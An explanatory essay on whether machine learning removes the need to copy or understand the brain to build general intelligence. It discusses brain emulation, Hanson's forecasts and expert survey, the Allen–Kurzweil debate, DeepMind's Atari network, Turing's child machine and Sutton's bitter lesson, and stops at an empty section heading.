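# Does machine learning remove the need to copy or understand the brain to build general intelligence?

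## Copying a brain, writing a program and learning from examples

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person. Engineers usually get a computer to do something by writing out the steps, but nobody has been able to write out the steps of general intelligence. Some writers concluded that to build AGI, engineers must either copy the human brain, the one working example, in software or wait for scientists to explain how it works. Machine learning puts that conclusion in doubt because a learning program gets its skill from examples, without anyone writing the skill down. How much doubt depends on what designers must still supply to a learning program, and on whether any of that has to come from the brain.

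### What counts as AGI

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the brain "in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper.

Authors still differ on what general intelligence means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, excluding physical skills. It tests ten mental abilities, weighted equally. OpenAI's models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in a definition reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025),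 require a machine that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". François Chollet, who designs tests for AI systems, measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

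Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that they already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks against several families of definition. The claim passed only where the definition counted task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test.

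Above all, the definition of general intelligence should not settle in advance whether building it requires copying or understanding the brain. The wide-range definition in the opening sentence concerns what a machine can do and leaves the mechanism open, as does the framework of Burnell and colleagues. Chollet's definition also leaves the mechanism open, but under it a learner that needs a great many examples counts as less intelligent.

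### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by modelling its scanned cells and connections. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote the standard account of how it might go. It comes down to three steps:

1. Scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them. A map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections is a connectome.
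2. Model each type of cell: work out how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and how its connections change with use.
3. Run the model on a computer, starting from the scanned state, with a real or simulated body to supply its senses and carry out its movements.

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written a book about a society of such copies, compares the idea to running old software on a new computer in John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Suppose a firm depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete machine. A programmer could watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a similar one. Or the programmer could write an emulator, software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. "You can do this without understanding how the old software works," Hanson says. For a brain, the "old software" is whatever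 a particular person's cells and connections encode.

Sandberg and Bostrom make the same distinction. An emulation needs a database of low-level detail and the local rules by which the brain's state changes, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. They present this as a hypothesis and leave open how fine the detail must be. A computer emulator can ignore the original chip's electronics and reproduce only what the chip does to stored data, but nobody yet knows which of the brain's details an emulation can safely ignore.

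Emulating a brain is harder than emulating an old computer, partly because programmers can usually look up what each instruction of the computer's processor does, while researchers must first work out what the brain's cells do, one type at a time. No existing brain model has all the parts that Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists as necessary, which include hormones and wiring that changes with activity.

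### One spam filter written, another learned

Filtering junk email is a small enough task to show what learning replaces. A hand-written program, one whose rules for the task people wrote, might contain these lines:

- If the message contains both "free" and "prize", mark it as spam.
- If more than half of its letters are capitals, mark it as spam.
- If the sender is in the address book, let it through whatever the other rules say.

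The filter can do only what is in the list. When spammers start to write "fr3e", it misses those messages until a person adds a line, and when it blocks a genuine letter from a raffle, a person has to add an exception.

Machine learning means setting a program's behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on examples, or by trial and error. In a neural network, a program built from many simple connected units, those numbers are the weights. The smallest useful case has two. Let a filter count how often "free" and "meeting" occur in a message, multiply each count by a weight, and add the results. A total above zero means spam. Say the weights currently stand at 0.2 for "free" and −0.5 for "meeting", and the next training example is a message that a user has marked as spam:

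"Free prize! Claim your free gift before our meeting."

"Free" occurs twice and "meeting" once, so the total is (0.2 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) = −0.1, and the filter wrongly lets the message through. When spam gets through, the training rule adds 0.1 times each word's count to that word's weight. When the filter blocks a genuine message, the rule subtracts the same amount. When the filter is right, the weights stay the same. Here, the weight for "free" rises by 0.1 × 2 to 0.4, and the weight for "meeting" rises by 0.1 × 1 to −0.4. The same message now totals (0.4 × 2) + (−0.4 × 1) = 0.4, so the filter classifies it as spam. Training repeats this process over thousands of messages.

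A person wrote the correcting rule, but nobody chose the weight of 0.4 for "free". Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 machine, the perceptron, learned in essentially this way, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts. Modern networks have far more weights, arranged in layers, and use backpropagation to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error.

The toy filter also relies on assumptions that it didn't learn from examples. If a message contains "free" ten times, more than any of its examples did, the filter returns a total of 4, because its design adds the same amount for each "free" and ignores word order. Every learner starts with assumptions like these before it receives any data. They are called its inductive bias, and they determine how it generalizes beyond its examples. Without them, a filter could only look up messages it had already processed.

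### From written rules to raw pixels

A genuine message might read, "I'm free at two and free again at four, if you still want the meeting." It contains "free" twice and "meeting" once, just like the spam above. No pair of weights can separate the two messages, because somebody chose to count only those two words. Measurements like these word counts are called features, and the main stages in the field's history differ in how programs get them.

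At first, people wrote the rules themselves. Later they wrote the features and the machine learned how to combine them, as in the two-weight filter. Much of the skilled work was then in finding good features. For the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, a programmer might have supplied the distance from ball to paddle and the number of bricks left. In the latest stage, the machine learns both the features and how to combine them from raw input. These stages describe the usual practice, but the ideas came in a different order. The perceptron was already learning in 1958, but computers were too weak to take it much further and funding was short, so most of the field went back to writing instructions.

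Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the company DeepMind built a clear example of the latest stage, a network described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Most earlier successes of this type on images had relied on hand-crafted features. This network received the pixels of seven Atari games from the 1980s, with no hand-crafted features or game-specific information. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), by the same group, presented a fuller version on 49 games.

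It learned by trial and error, a method whose technical name is reinforcement learning. The network takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one number for each joystick action: an estimate of the points still to come if the player takes that action now and plays well afterwards. At first the program moves at random. As training goes on, it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each move it compares the estimate with a target:

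target = points just won + 0.99 × (highest estimate on the next screen)

The factor 0.99 makes later points count for slightly less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate for "left" in Breakout was 3.0, that the move knocked out a brick worth 1 point, and that the highest estimate for any move on the next screen is 2.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 3.475, so training adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for "left" from 3.0 towards 3.475. The spam filter was corrected in the same way, but using messages marked by a user instead of the game score.

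After training on 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of play, the network of Mnih and colleagues beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games, it reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score. In Breakout, it found the best strategy, digging a tunnel up one side of the wall and sending the ball in behind the bricks, which nobody had programmed into it. It made little progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to plan much further ahead. The group trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

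Nobody wrote this system's rules, therefore, but people did make decisions about how it would learn. They chose its architecture, the layout of a network's parts and connections: three layers of small filters that slide across the image, then a layer of 512 units, then the outputs. That layout has an inductive bias, since it builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape matters in the same way wherever it appears on the screen. People also chose the game score as the training objective, but during training they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. Mnih and colleagues grant that this may have hurt the network's performance, since it could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. People chose the data too, including which games to use, and tuned the remaining settings by informal search on five of those games. People building a spam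 filter also make decisions about data, such as whose inbox to use and whose opinion of what counts as junk.

### Three claims about the brain

Even when a program learns its rules from data, the brain could still be essential to building general intelligence in three ways. People who argue about AGI often switch between them.

The emulation claim is that AGI requires copying a brain in software, or will first be achieved that way. The understanding claim is that AGI requires a scientific explanation of how the brain produces intelligence. The principles claim is that AGI requires some of the brain's learning rules or built-in structure, but doesn't require a copy of the brain or a full explanation of it.

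Hanson's emulator shows how the emulation claim could be true even if the understanding claim is false. He holds that engineers need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to know everything about the brain's parts without any insight into how they produce intelligence. If the first AGI were such a copy, it would run before anybody could explain it. Whether copying without this insight can work is disputed, and *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* presents the pessimistic case.

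AGI could also turn out to require understanding the brain but not copying it. Suppose every attempt at AGI failed until neuroscientists found out how the brain generalises from a few cases, and engineers then put that theory into ordinary software. The understanding claim would have been right, even though nobody had scanned a brain. Neuroscientists already regularly explain individual brain functions with models far simpler than the tissue.

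The Atari network illustrates the principles claim. Its sliding filters go back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who probed the visual cortex of cats and found that successive layers of neurons respond to more and more complex details. Engineers borrowed that arrangement without copying a cat's brain or having a theory of intelligence. If AGI needed only a few such borrowings, the principles claim would be true and the other two false. *8 examples* has the same author as a post titled "Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain".

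All three claims could also be false. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine, and The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots, as strikingly unlike a brain. An AGI built from such parts would be evidence against the principles claim, though how strong would depend on what counts as borrowing from the brain. The artificial neuron descends from a 1943 attempt by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to describe real nerve cells, but the historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that their framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. So even the oldest idea borrowed from the brain may have been based on a mistaken picture of it. A borrowed idea can also be useful without being necessary. The sliding filters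 helped a network play Breakout, but another layout, not based on studies of cats, might have worked as well.

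## The case that general intelligence must wait on the brain

Writers who expect AGI to come by way of the brain disagree about whether anyone must understand the brain first. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that engineers need a deep scientific account of human cognition before they can write the software, and that such an account is a very long way off. Robin Hanson expects researchers to take centuries to work out how to build intelligence themselves, so he concludes that they will probably copy a brain first.

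### Why Allen and Greaves expected the software to be late

Allen and Greaves were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expects machines to overtake human intelligence by about 2045, an event that he and others call the singularity. Kurzweil bases the date on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves object that this "law" only summarises past progress and could stop holding at any time. They also point out that a faster computer runs today's programs faster without making them any more intelligent. Greater intelligence requires better software, which they think requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

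They expect this understanding to come slowly because of what they call the complexity brake. As scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they uncover more that needs explaining, which requires more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. Kurzweil's law, by contrast, holds that each advance speeds up the next. Neuroscience also advances in unpredictable jumps, such as the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connection between neurons.

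The research group AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, breaks the argument down in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Engineers could get the software by three routes, and Allen and Greaves thought each of them too slow for 2045:

1. Understand the brain in detail and build on the explanation. To do this in time, brain science would have to speed up massively, and they saw no sign that it would.
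2. Duplicate a brain. Even a good scan doesn't show how the brain's parts behave, and they saw no exponential growth in knowledge of that either.
3. Build something equivalent to a brain from scratch. AI research seemed to them far from doing this, its progress was not exponential, and the complexity brake would slow it too.

Machine learning belongs to the third route, where Allen and Greaves's case is weakest. A complexity brake on theories delays engineers only if they need the theory before they can build the machine, and with a learning program they may not need it. AI Impacts objects more generally that Allen and Greaves offer no measure of how fast either field is moving or how far it has to go. Without one, a reader can't infer "not by 2045" from "progress is slow". AI Impacts adds that people with at least as much expertise disagree with them.

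It is also hard to tell how viable Allen and Greaves consider the third route, building from scratch. In their strongest passage they write, "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" for a singularity. Taken literally, that is the understanding claim, and it rules out any machine whose builders lack a theory of thought. But then Allen and Greaves would have had no reason to discuss building from scratch as a separate option. Perhaps they meant that engineers taking this route would also need a theory of cognition, but could get it from AI research instead of neuroscience. On that reading, engineers have to understand intelligence but not necessarily the brain.

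Their conclusion is also narrower than its strong wording suggests. They allow that a singularity might happen one day, but they doubt that machines will far surpass people by Kurzweil's deadline. Someone could agree with them and still expect a machine with an ordinary person's range of abilities well before then.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine, *Technology Review*, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from both sides. He first defends his law by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one particle, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. Similarly, he argues, single inventions are unpredictable, but the price and capacity of computing follow a regular path. He grants that particular technologies reach their limits. Engineers in the 1950s could shrink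 vacuum tubes only so far, but the pressure to find a replacement grew as they approached the limit. This defence concerns only hardware, though, and Allen and Greaves had argued that the main difficulty was software.

Kurzweil's stronger objection to the complexity brake concerns the brain itself. He attributes to Allen the view that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, which he says is impossible because the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for each. The brain must therefore reuse a smaller set of designs. He estimates that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms, with massive redundancy even in the connections between them. If he is right, neuroscientists have much less to explain than the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would suggest.

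They might still find it hard to explain, because a short design can take a long time to work out. The blog's author also warns Kurzweil against judging the complexity of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, by that of the cerebellum, a smaller region with very repetitive circuits.

Kurzweil also denies wanting to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding what it does. He wants researchers to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, then use the methods they discover to guide AI design. This resembles the principles claim, except that Kurzweil says only that borrowed methods "can accelerate" the work. He adds that much of AI has advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. On his view, then, AI research can go on without the brain's methods, though more slowly.

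### Copying without an explanation

Hanson wrote his own reply, *Allen & Greaves On Ems* ("em" is his short word for a brain emulation), to their case against duplicating a brain, which rests on a comparison with birds. Allen and Greaves say that a programmer simulating a bird's flight needs both a complete diagram of its anatomy and knowledge of how everything works together. They report that researchers have made hundreds of attempts, with many organisms, to chain simulated neurons together, and always found that they also needed to know what role the neurons play, how their connections develop, and how groups of them turn raw stimuli into information.

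Hanson calls this confused. He says a detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would fly whether or not its programmer understood flight. Engineers a century ago built planes because they were much better at finding abstract principles of flight than at simulating birds. That doesn't show that anyone must understand a brain abstractly before emulating it. People need to understand a system to know which details they can safely leave out, but they don't need that understanding if they can keep every detail. Hanson compares emulating a brain this way to playing a recording of a song, which takes no understanding of the music.

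The comparison with a recording is weak because a recording produces the same sounds every time, while an emulated brain has to respond properly to things that never happened to the original. To make it do so, the programmer needs the rules by which the brain's state changes, as Sandberg and Bostrom accept in their roadmap, and these rules have to be accurate enough that small errors don't build up. "Keeping all the details" also means measuring them first. A microphone does that for a song, but nobody has an equivalent for a living brain.

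Even so, the failures that Allen and Greaves cite don't prove them right. Researchers in 2011 had neither the data nor the computing power to include everything, so they had to simplify, and Hanson agrees that simplifying takes understanding. Their models may have failed for lack of a theory of what the neurons were for, or for lack of measurements of the neurons themselves. Researchers have since become much better at gathering some of that data. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, describes a complete reconstruction of an adult fruit fly's brain.

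Hanson has another reason to expect that a copy can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. The brain's job is to process signals, and a signal processor works well only if its signals are largely insulated from everything else going on in it. A biologist commenting on Hanson's post doubted that this holds for long-term memory, since alcohol and concussion disturb it. Hanson replied that reading and writing memories is part of the signal processing and must be equally robust. But his argument is about how a well-designed processor would work, so a modeller can't use it to determine which chemical processes carry signals in an actual brain.

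### How Hanson reached two to four centuries

Copying the brain could be possible without coming first. Hanson expects it to come first because he guesses that emulation will arrive within roughly a century and thinks that AI built by the usual methods will take longer. He bases the second forecast on an informal survey he began in 2012 with *AI Progress Estimate*.

Hanson asked people who had worked in some field of AI for about twenty years how far the field had come in that time, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. His own answer, for the methods based on probability that he knew best, was 5–10%. Others at the same conference roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps up the same pace, then:

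years still to go = 20 ÷ *f* − 20

At 10%, that is 20 ÷ 0.10 − 20 = 180 years, and at 5%, it is 20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 = 380 years. Hanson rounds this to two to four centuries for a typical field. He expects a broadly capable AI to take longer, because it would need human-level ability in most fields at once.

Hanson kept adding answers until 2017. The table lists the answers from named experts that fit the question, as he reported them and AI Impacts tabulated them in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The last column applies the formula above.

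| Expert, year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
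| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | No particular field | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
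| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts found a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, which would put its arrival in 2392. Mitchell's answer gives the same figure, since it implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had already been worked and another 8 passed between 2012 and 2020.

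### Problems with the survey

Hanson asked experts he met at conferences, private events and talks rather than choosing them systematically. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy objected to surveys of this kind in 2016, describing the sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". According to *AGI Timelines* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson set aside surveys with validated methods in favour of his own.

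A larger survey from 2016 shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers almost the same question as Hanson and extrapolated from 107 answers in the same way. The median was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's 372. Hanson suggested that the difference arose because he limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts applied that limit, only eight people were left, and their median was 142 years, still well under half of Hanson's figure. Researchers with less than ten years' experience gave answers that implied 24 years.

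The veterans may have been more pessimistic because they had seen more problems turn out to be hard. Or most of the progress may have been recent, so that a veteran's average included many slow years that a newcomer's did not. AI Impacts considers both explanations, but the survey data can't show which is right. The two samples also covered different fields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which the 2016 survey missed and which may well matter for AGI. It also included Meese, who studies human vision. His estimate of 5%, with progress slowing, is evidence about how fast scientists are coming to understand the brain, so it supports Allen and Greaves more than it supports a forecast for AI.

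It is also unclear what "5% of the way" measures. Hanson told people to judge a field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. This sensibly kept them from picking out in hindsight the parts that had gone well, but it didn't define a unit of progress. Cardie put progress in language at 20% and Kautz, three years later, put it at 10%, a difference of a century in the implied forecast. Faltings and Kautz both thought that programs had reached human level two decades earlier at constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions), but Rossi gave 10% for the closely related field of constraint reasoning. Peter Norvig answered that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, which doesn't convert into a percentage.

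The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the next twenty years will cover the same distance as the last twenty. Suppose instead that a field covers twice as much ground in each five-year period as in the one before. In its first twenty years it covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units. If that is 5% of the way, the whole distance is 300 units, which the field covers in about 41 years. After the first twenty years it has about 21 to go, compared with 380 if progress were steady.

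Of the nine experts in Hanson's survey whose views AI Impacts counted, four said progress was speeding up, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing down. All four who said it was speeding up answered in 2014 or later, and three of them dated the change to the preceding two to five years, roughly when networks like the Atari player began to do well. In the 2016 survey, 67% reported acceleration. These answers count against assuming a constant pace, but they don't establish a doubling every five years.

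The straight line also has an odd consequence for computing power. Suppose that a given sum of money buys ten times as much computing every eight years. Researchers would have gained a factor of about 300 over the twenty years before 2012, and would gain a factor of more than 10⁴⁶ over the next 372. Human-level AI would then need vastly more computing than evolution could have used to produce people. The way to avoid this conclusion is to argue that AI lacks ideas and that computing hardly matters. Hanson can't easily argue that, because he has suggested that researchers find better algorithms largely because hardware improves.

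### Why learning did not change Hanson's forecast

Hanson was considering machine learning as well as hand-written programs. He describes the usual methods as hand-coded algorithms "including statistics", and machine learning is largely a statistical method. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (2017), he refers to software that people "write (or train)". He had also worked in the statistical part of the field, as an AI researcher at Lockheed and then at NASA from 1985 to 1993. When he presented a paper on probability at the main international AI conference in 1991, someone in the audience asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. By 2012, he wrote, the mathematical side had won.

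Hanson had considered machine learning and thought it unlikely to change the pace of progress very much. He gave his reasons in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. His first reason is that researchers have been through several booms, and in each one people pointed to impressive demonstrations as proof that this time was different. He accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a large step, but thinks it was no larger than other steps in seventy years of computing. Most innovation, he says, consists of many small improvements. Even the most cited papers in a field receive a small share of its citations, and the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800.

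Hanson also trusts experienced researchers to see what a demonstration leaves out. When a program masters a hard game, they can list the simplifying assumptions that made the game manageable, while someone new to AI thinks the program could soon do anything. Hanson recalls that people in the 1960s thought solving chess would mean solving everything.

His remaining reason is that he thinks intelligence consists of a great many tools, most of them useful only for certain kinds of problem, so no single discovery could supply most of it. He doubts that researchers could yet match even an insect at all the small, messy problems it solves, although they have enough hardware. If he is right, a better learning method is just one more tool. But proponents of machine learning expect one training method to produce many tools from data, without anyone inventing each one. Neither the number of tools nor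 a survey of how quickly people used to invent them can show whether that will work.

Later results fit Hanson's forecast badly. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4. These percentages don't measure the same thing as Hanson's, but a gain that large between two models is hard to reconcile with a field that needs twenty years to cover a twentieth of the distance. In 2019, Hanson said his view could be changed by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or by signs that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important architectural feature.

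### A claim about order

Hanson forecasts a date for ordinary AI, however distant, so he plainly doesn't think that AGI requires a copied brain. He accepts only the emulation claim's prediction that the copy will come first, which he thinks would hold even if emulation took many centuries.

None of the other writers here holds the strict version either. Sandberg and Bostrom describe how emulation might work without arguing that nothing else could. Allen and Greaves treat copying as one slow route among others, and Kurzweil says he never proposed it in the form they attacked. Showing that machines can be intelligent without being copies of brains therefore doesn't refute any of them. To answer Hanson, a critic has to show that ordinary AI will produce general intelligence before emulation does. To answer Allen and Greaves, a critic has to show that engineers can do this without a theory of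 cognition.

Even if brain emulations arrive before ordinary AI, the gap could be short in calendar time. Some readers of Hanson's book told him that emulations would invent ordinary AI within hours. He replied with an estimate based on doublings of the world economy, which now take about fifteen years each. If ordinary AI is three centuries away at that rate, it is twenty doublings away. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and he expects an economy of emulations to double every month or faster. Ordinary AI would then follow about ten months after emulations. Hanson still calls this a long era, because emulations would run so much faster than people that they would experience at least ten centuries in that time.

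Hanson has also bet that emulations will come before AGI built from scratch. The forecaster Matthew Barnett took the other side and posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The 71 users who had answered collectively gave Hanson a 3% chance. This is better evidence that his view had become unusual than that it is wrong, because the forecasters chose to take part, much like the people at Hanson's conferences.

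Hanson has since put the point less firmly. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI to transform the economy at some time in the next few centuries, perhaps as brain emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms". A magazine asked six experts, at a time when machines could already write stories and make pictures from a description, for the year by which AGI would be as likely as not. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson answered that it probably won't be here until 2150. That is about forty years before the earliest date for ordinary AI based on his 2012 figures. He may have come to expect faster progress, but the question didn't specify a route to AGI, so a machine running a copied brain would also have counted.

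## The case that learning from examples removes the need

The argument that machine learning makes the brain unnecessary has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who expect AGI to come by way of the brain rely on the fact that nobody can specify intelligence, meaning write down rules that would produce it.
2. Learning produces competence that nobody specified.
3. A machine can reach general competence by learning from data that people can get.
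4. So AGI requires neither a copy of the brain nor an explanation of it.

Premises 1 and 2 only remove a reason to think that engineers need the brain. The conclusion depends on premise 3, because if learning could produce only specialists, such as a program that only plays Breakout, engineers might still have to copy or understand the brain to build general intelligence.

Premise 1 describes Allen and Greaves well, since they thought nobody could create the software without a deep scientific account of cognition. It describes Hanson less well, because he based his forecast on how slowly experts reported progress. He could accept the conclusion and still expect emulations to arrive first. The conclusion also does not refute the principles claim, because a machine may need some of the brain's built-in structure to learn well.

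There is little left to dispute in premise 2. The Atari network found the tunnel strategy in Breakout by itself, and DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess without human games to copy. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, discussed AlphaZero with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). Sutton, who plays chess, was surprised by how well the program did by giving up pieces for a better position and waiting a long time to benefit from it. AlphaZero developed that style of play through a learning procedure that people wrote, without anyone programming the style itself.

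Premise 3 is a much stronger claim. For it to be true, machines must be able to learn skills across about as wide a range as a person's, and enough data of the right kind must exist. Some critics offer proofs that learning can't produce that range of skill, while others point to how much data machines need or to their errors on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Defenders of premise 3 have reasons to expect it to be true, but no proof.

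### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) made most of this argument in the paper that proposed his imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. He considered the objection that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. Rules might tell a driver what to do at a red light and at a green one, for example, but not what to do when a faulty signal shows both. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every situation. But he distinguished these "rules of conduct", which people follow consciously, from "laws of behaviour", the natural laws that govern a person's body. People may obey laws of behaviour even if nobody can list them.

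He then estimated how long it would take to write the program by hand. He thought a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish if they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion). He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

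Turing proposed instead to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that people could easily program something similar. He didn't expect the first design to be right, so people would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the design as the hereditary material, the changes as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it.

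Turing also saw that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. So he rejected the understanding claim, at least for the finished mind. The experimenter has to understand the child program but not the adult program it becomes.

Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook was only a guess, and he admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference from the start. If children's brains turn out to contain a lot of mechanism, someone has to supply the machine with an equivalent, and the brain is an obvious place to look for one. The principles claim therefore depends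 largely on how much mechanism a child's brain starts with.

### The objection to "hand-coding"

Hanson often described the alternative to brain emulation as writing software by hand that would be as broadly smart as people. In 2016 a reader of his blog objected that this misdescribes machine learning. In the reader's example, DeepMind's Atari-playing system, people coded only a general learning framework, and the system got the content of its intelligence from experience.

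Someone in the same discussion replied that people hand-code learning systems too, because every such system has a part it couldn't have added to itself. Both statements are true, but Hanson's forecast depends on whether each new ability needs a new piece of hand-written design.

The Atari work doesn't settle this, because the same design worked for every game but needed separate training for each. Patel raised the same worry with Sutton about MuZero, a later DeepMind system. Sutton answered that DeepMind had not tried to build one agent for all the games, and that reinforcement learning doesn't prevent it in principle. He may be right, but if nobody has tried to make the design general, MuZero's results are not evidence that it can be.

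### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, offers a historical reason to expect the hand-written part to stay small. He reviews four fields in which researchers first built in what they knew and then lost to general methods that used far more computing:

- In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in an understanding of the game, and the result dismayed them.
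- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s set programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract against statistical methods, which won.
- In computer vision, researchers used to have programs look for edges or cylinder-like shapes. Neural networks that assume much less now perform much better.

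Sutton finds the same pattern in all four. Built-in knowledge helps at first, which pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off. As computing gets cheaper, someone else does better with search or learning, the two methods he thinks can keep using more computing power indefinitely. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand, and that researchers should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

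This is good evidence against hand-written programs but weaker evidence against needing to understand the brain, because the knowledge built into those programs was mostly expertise about the task or researchers' ideas of how their own minds worked. None of it was a tested scientific theory of cognition. Allen and Greaves could reply that nobody has tried building in such a theory because nobody has one.

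The chess example isn't about learning, which Sutton says played no big role in the 1997 program. The vision networks kept one assumption, convolution, meaning the sliding filters that go back to studies of cats. So one of Sutton's own examples kept an idea from the brain, although a small one.

All four cases also concern single tasks. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and needn't hold for the next seventy years. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with him and a former student, he says that researchers need sophisticated algorithms as well as computing power, so long as the algorithms improve as computing grows.

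### Birds, planes and the brain's complexity

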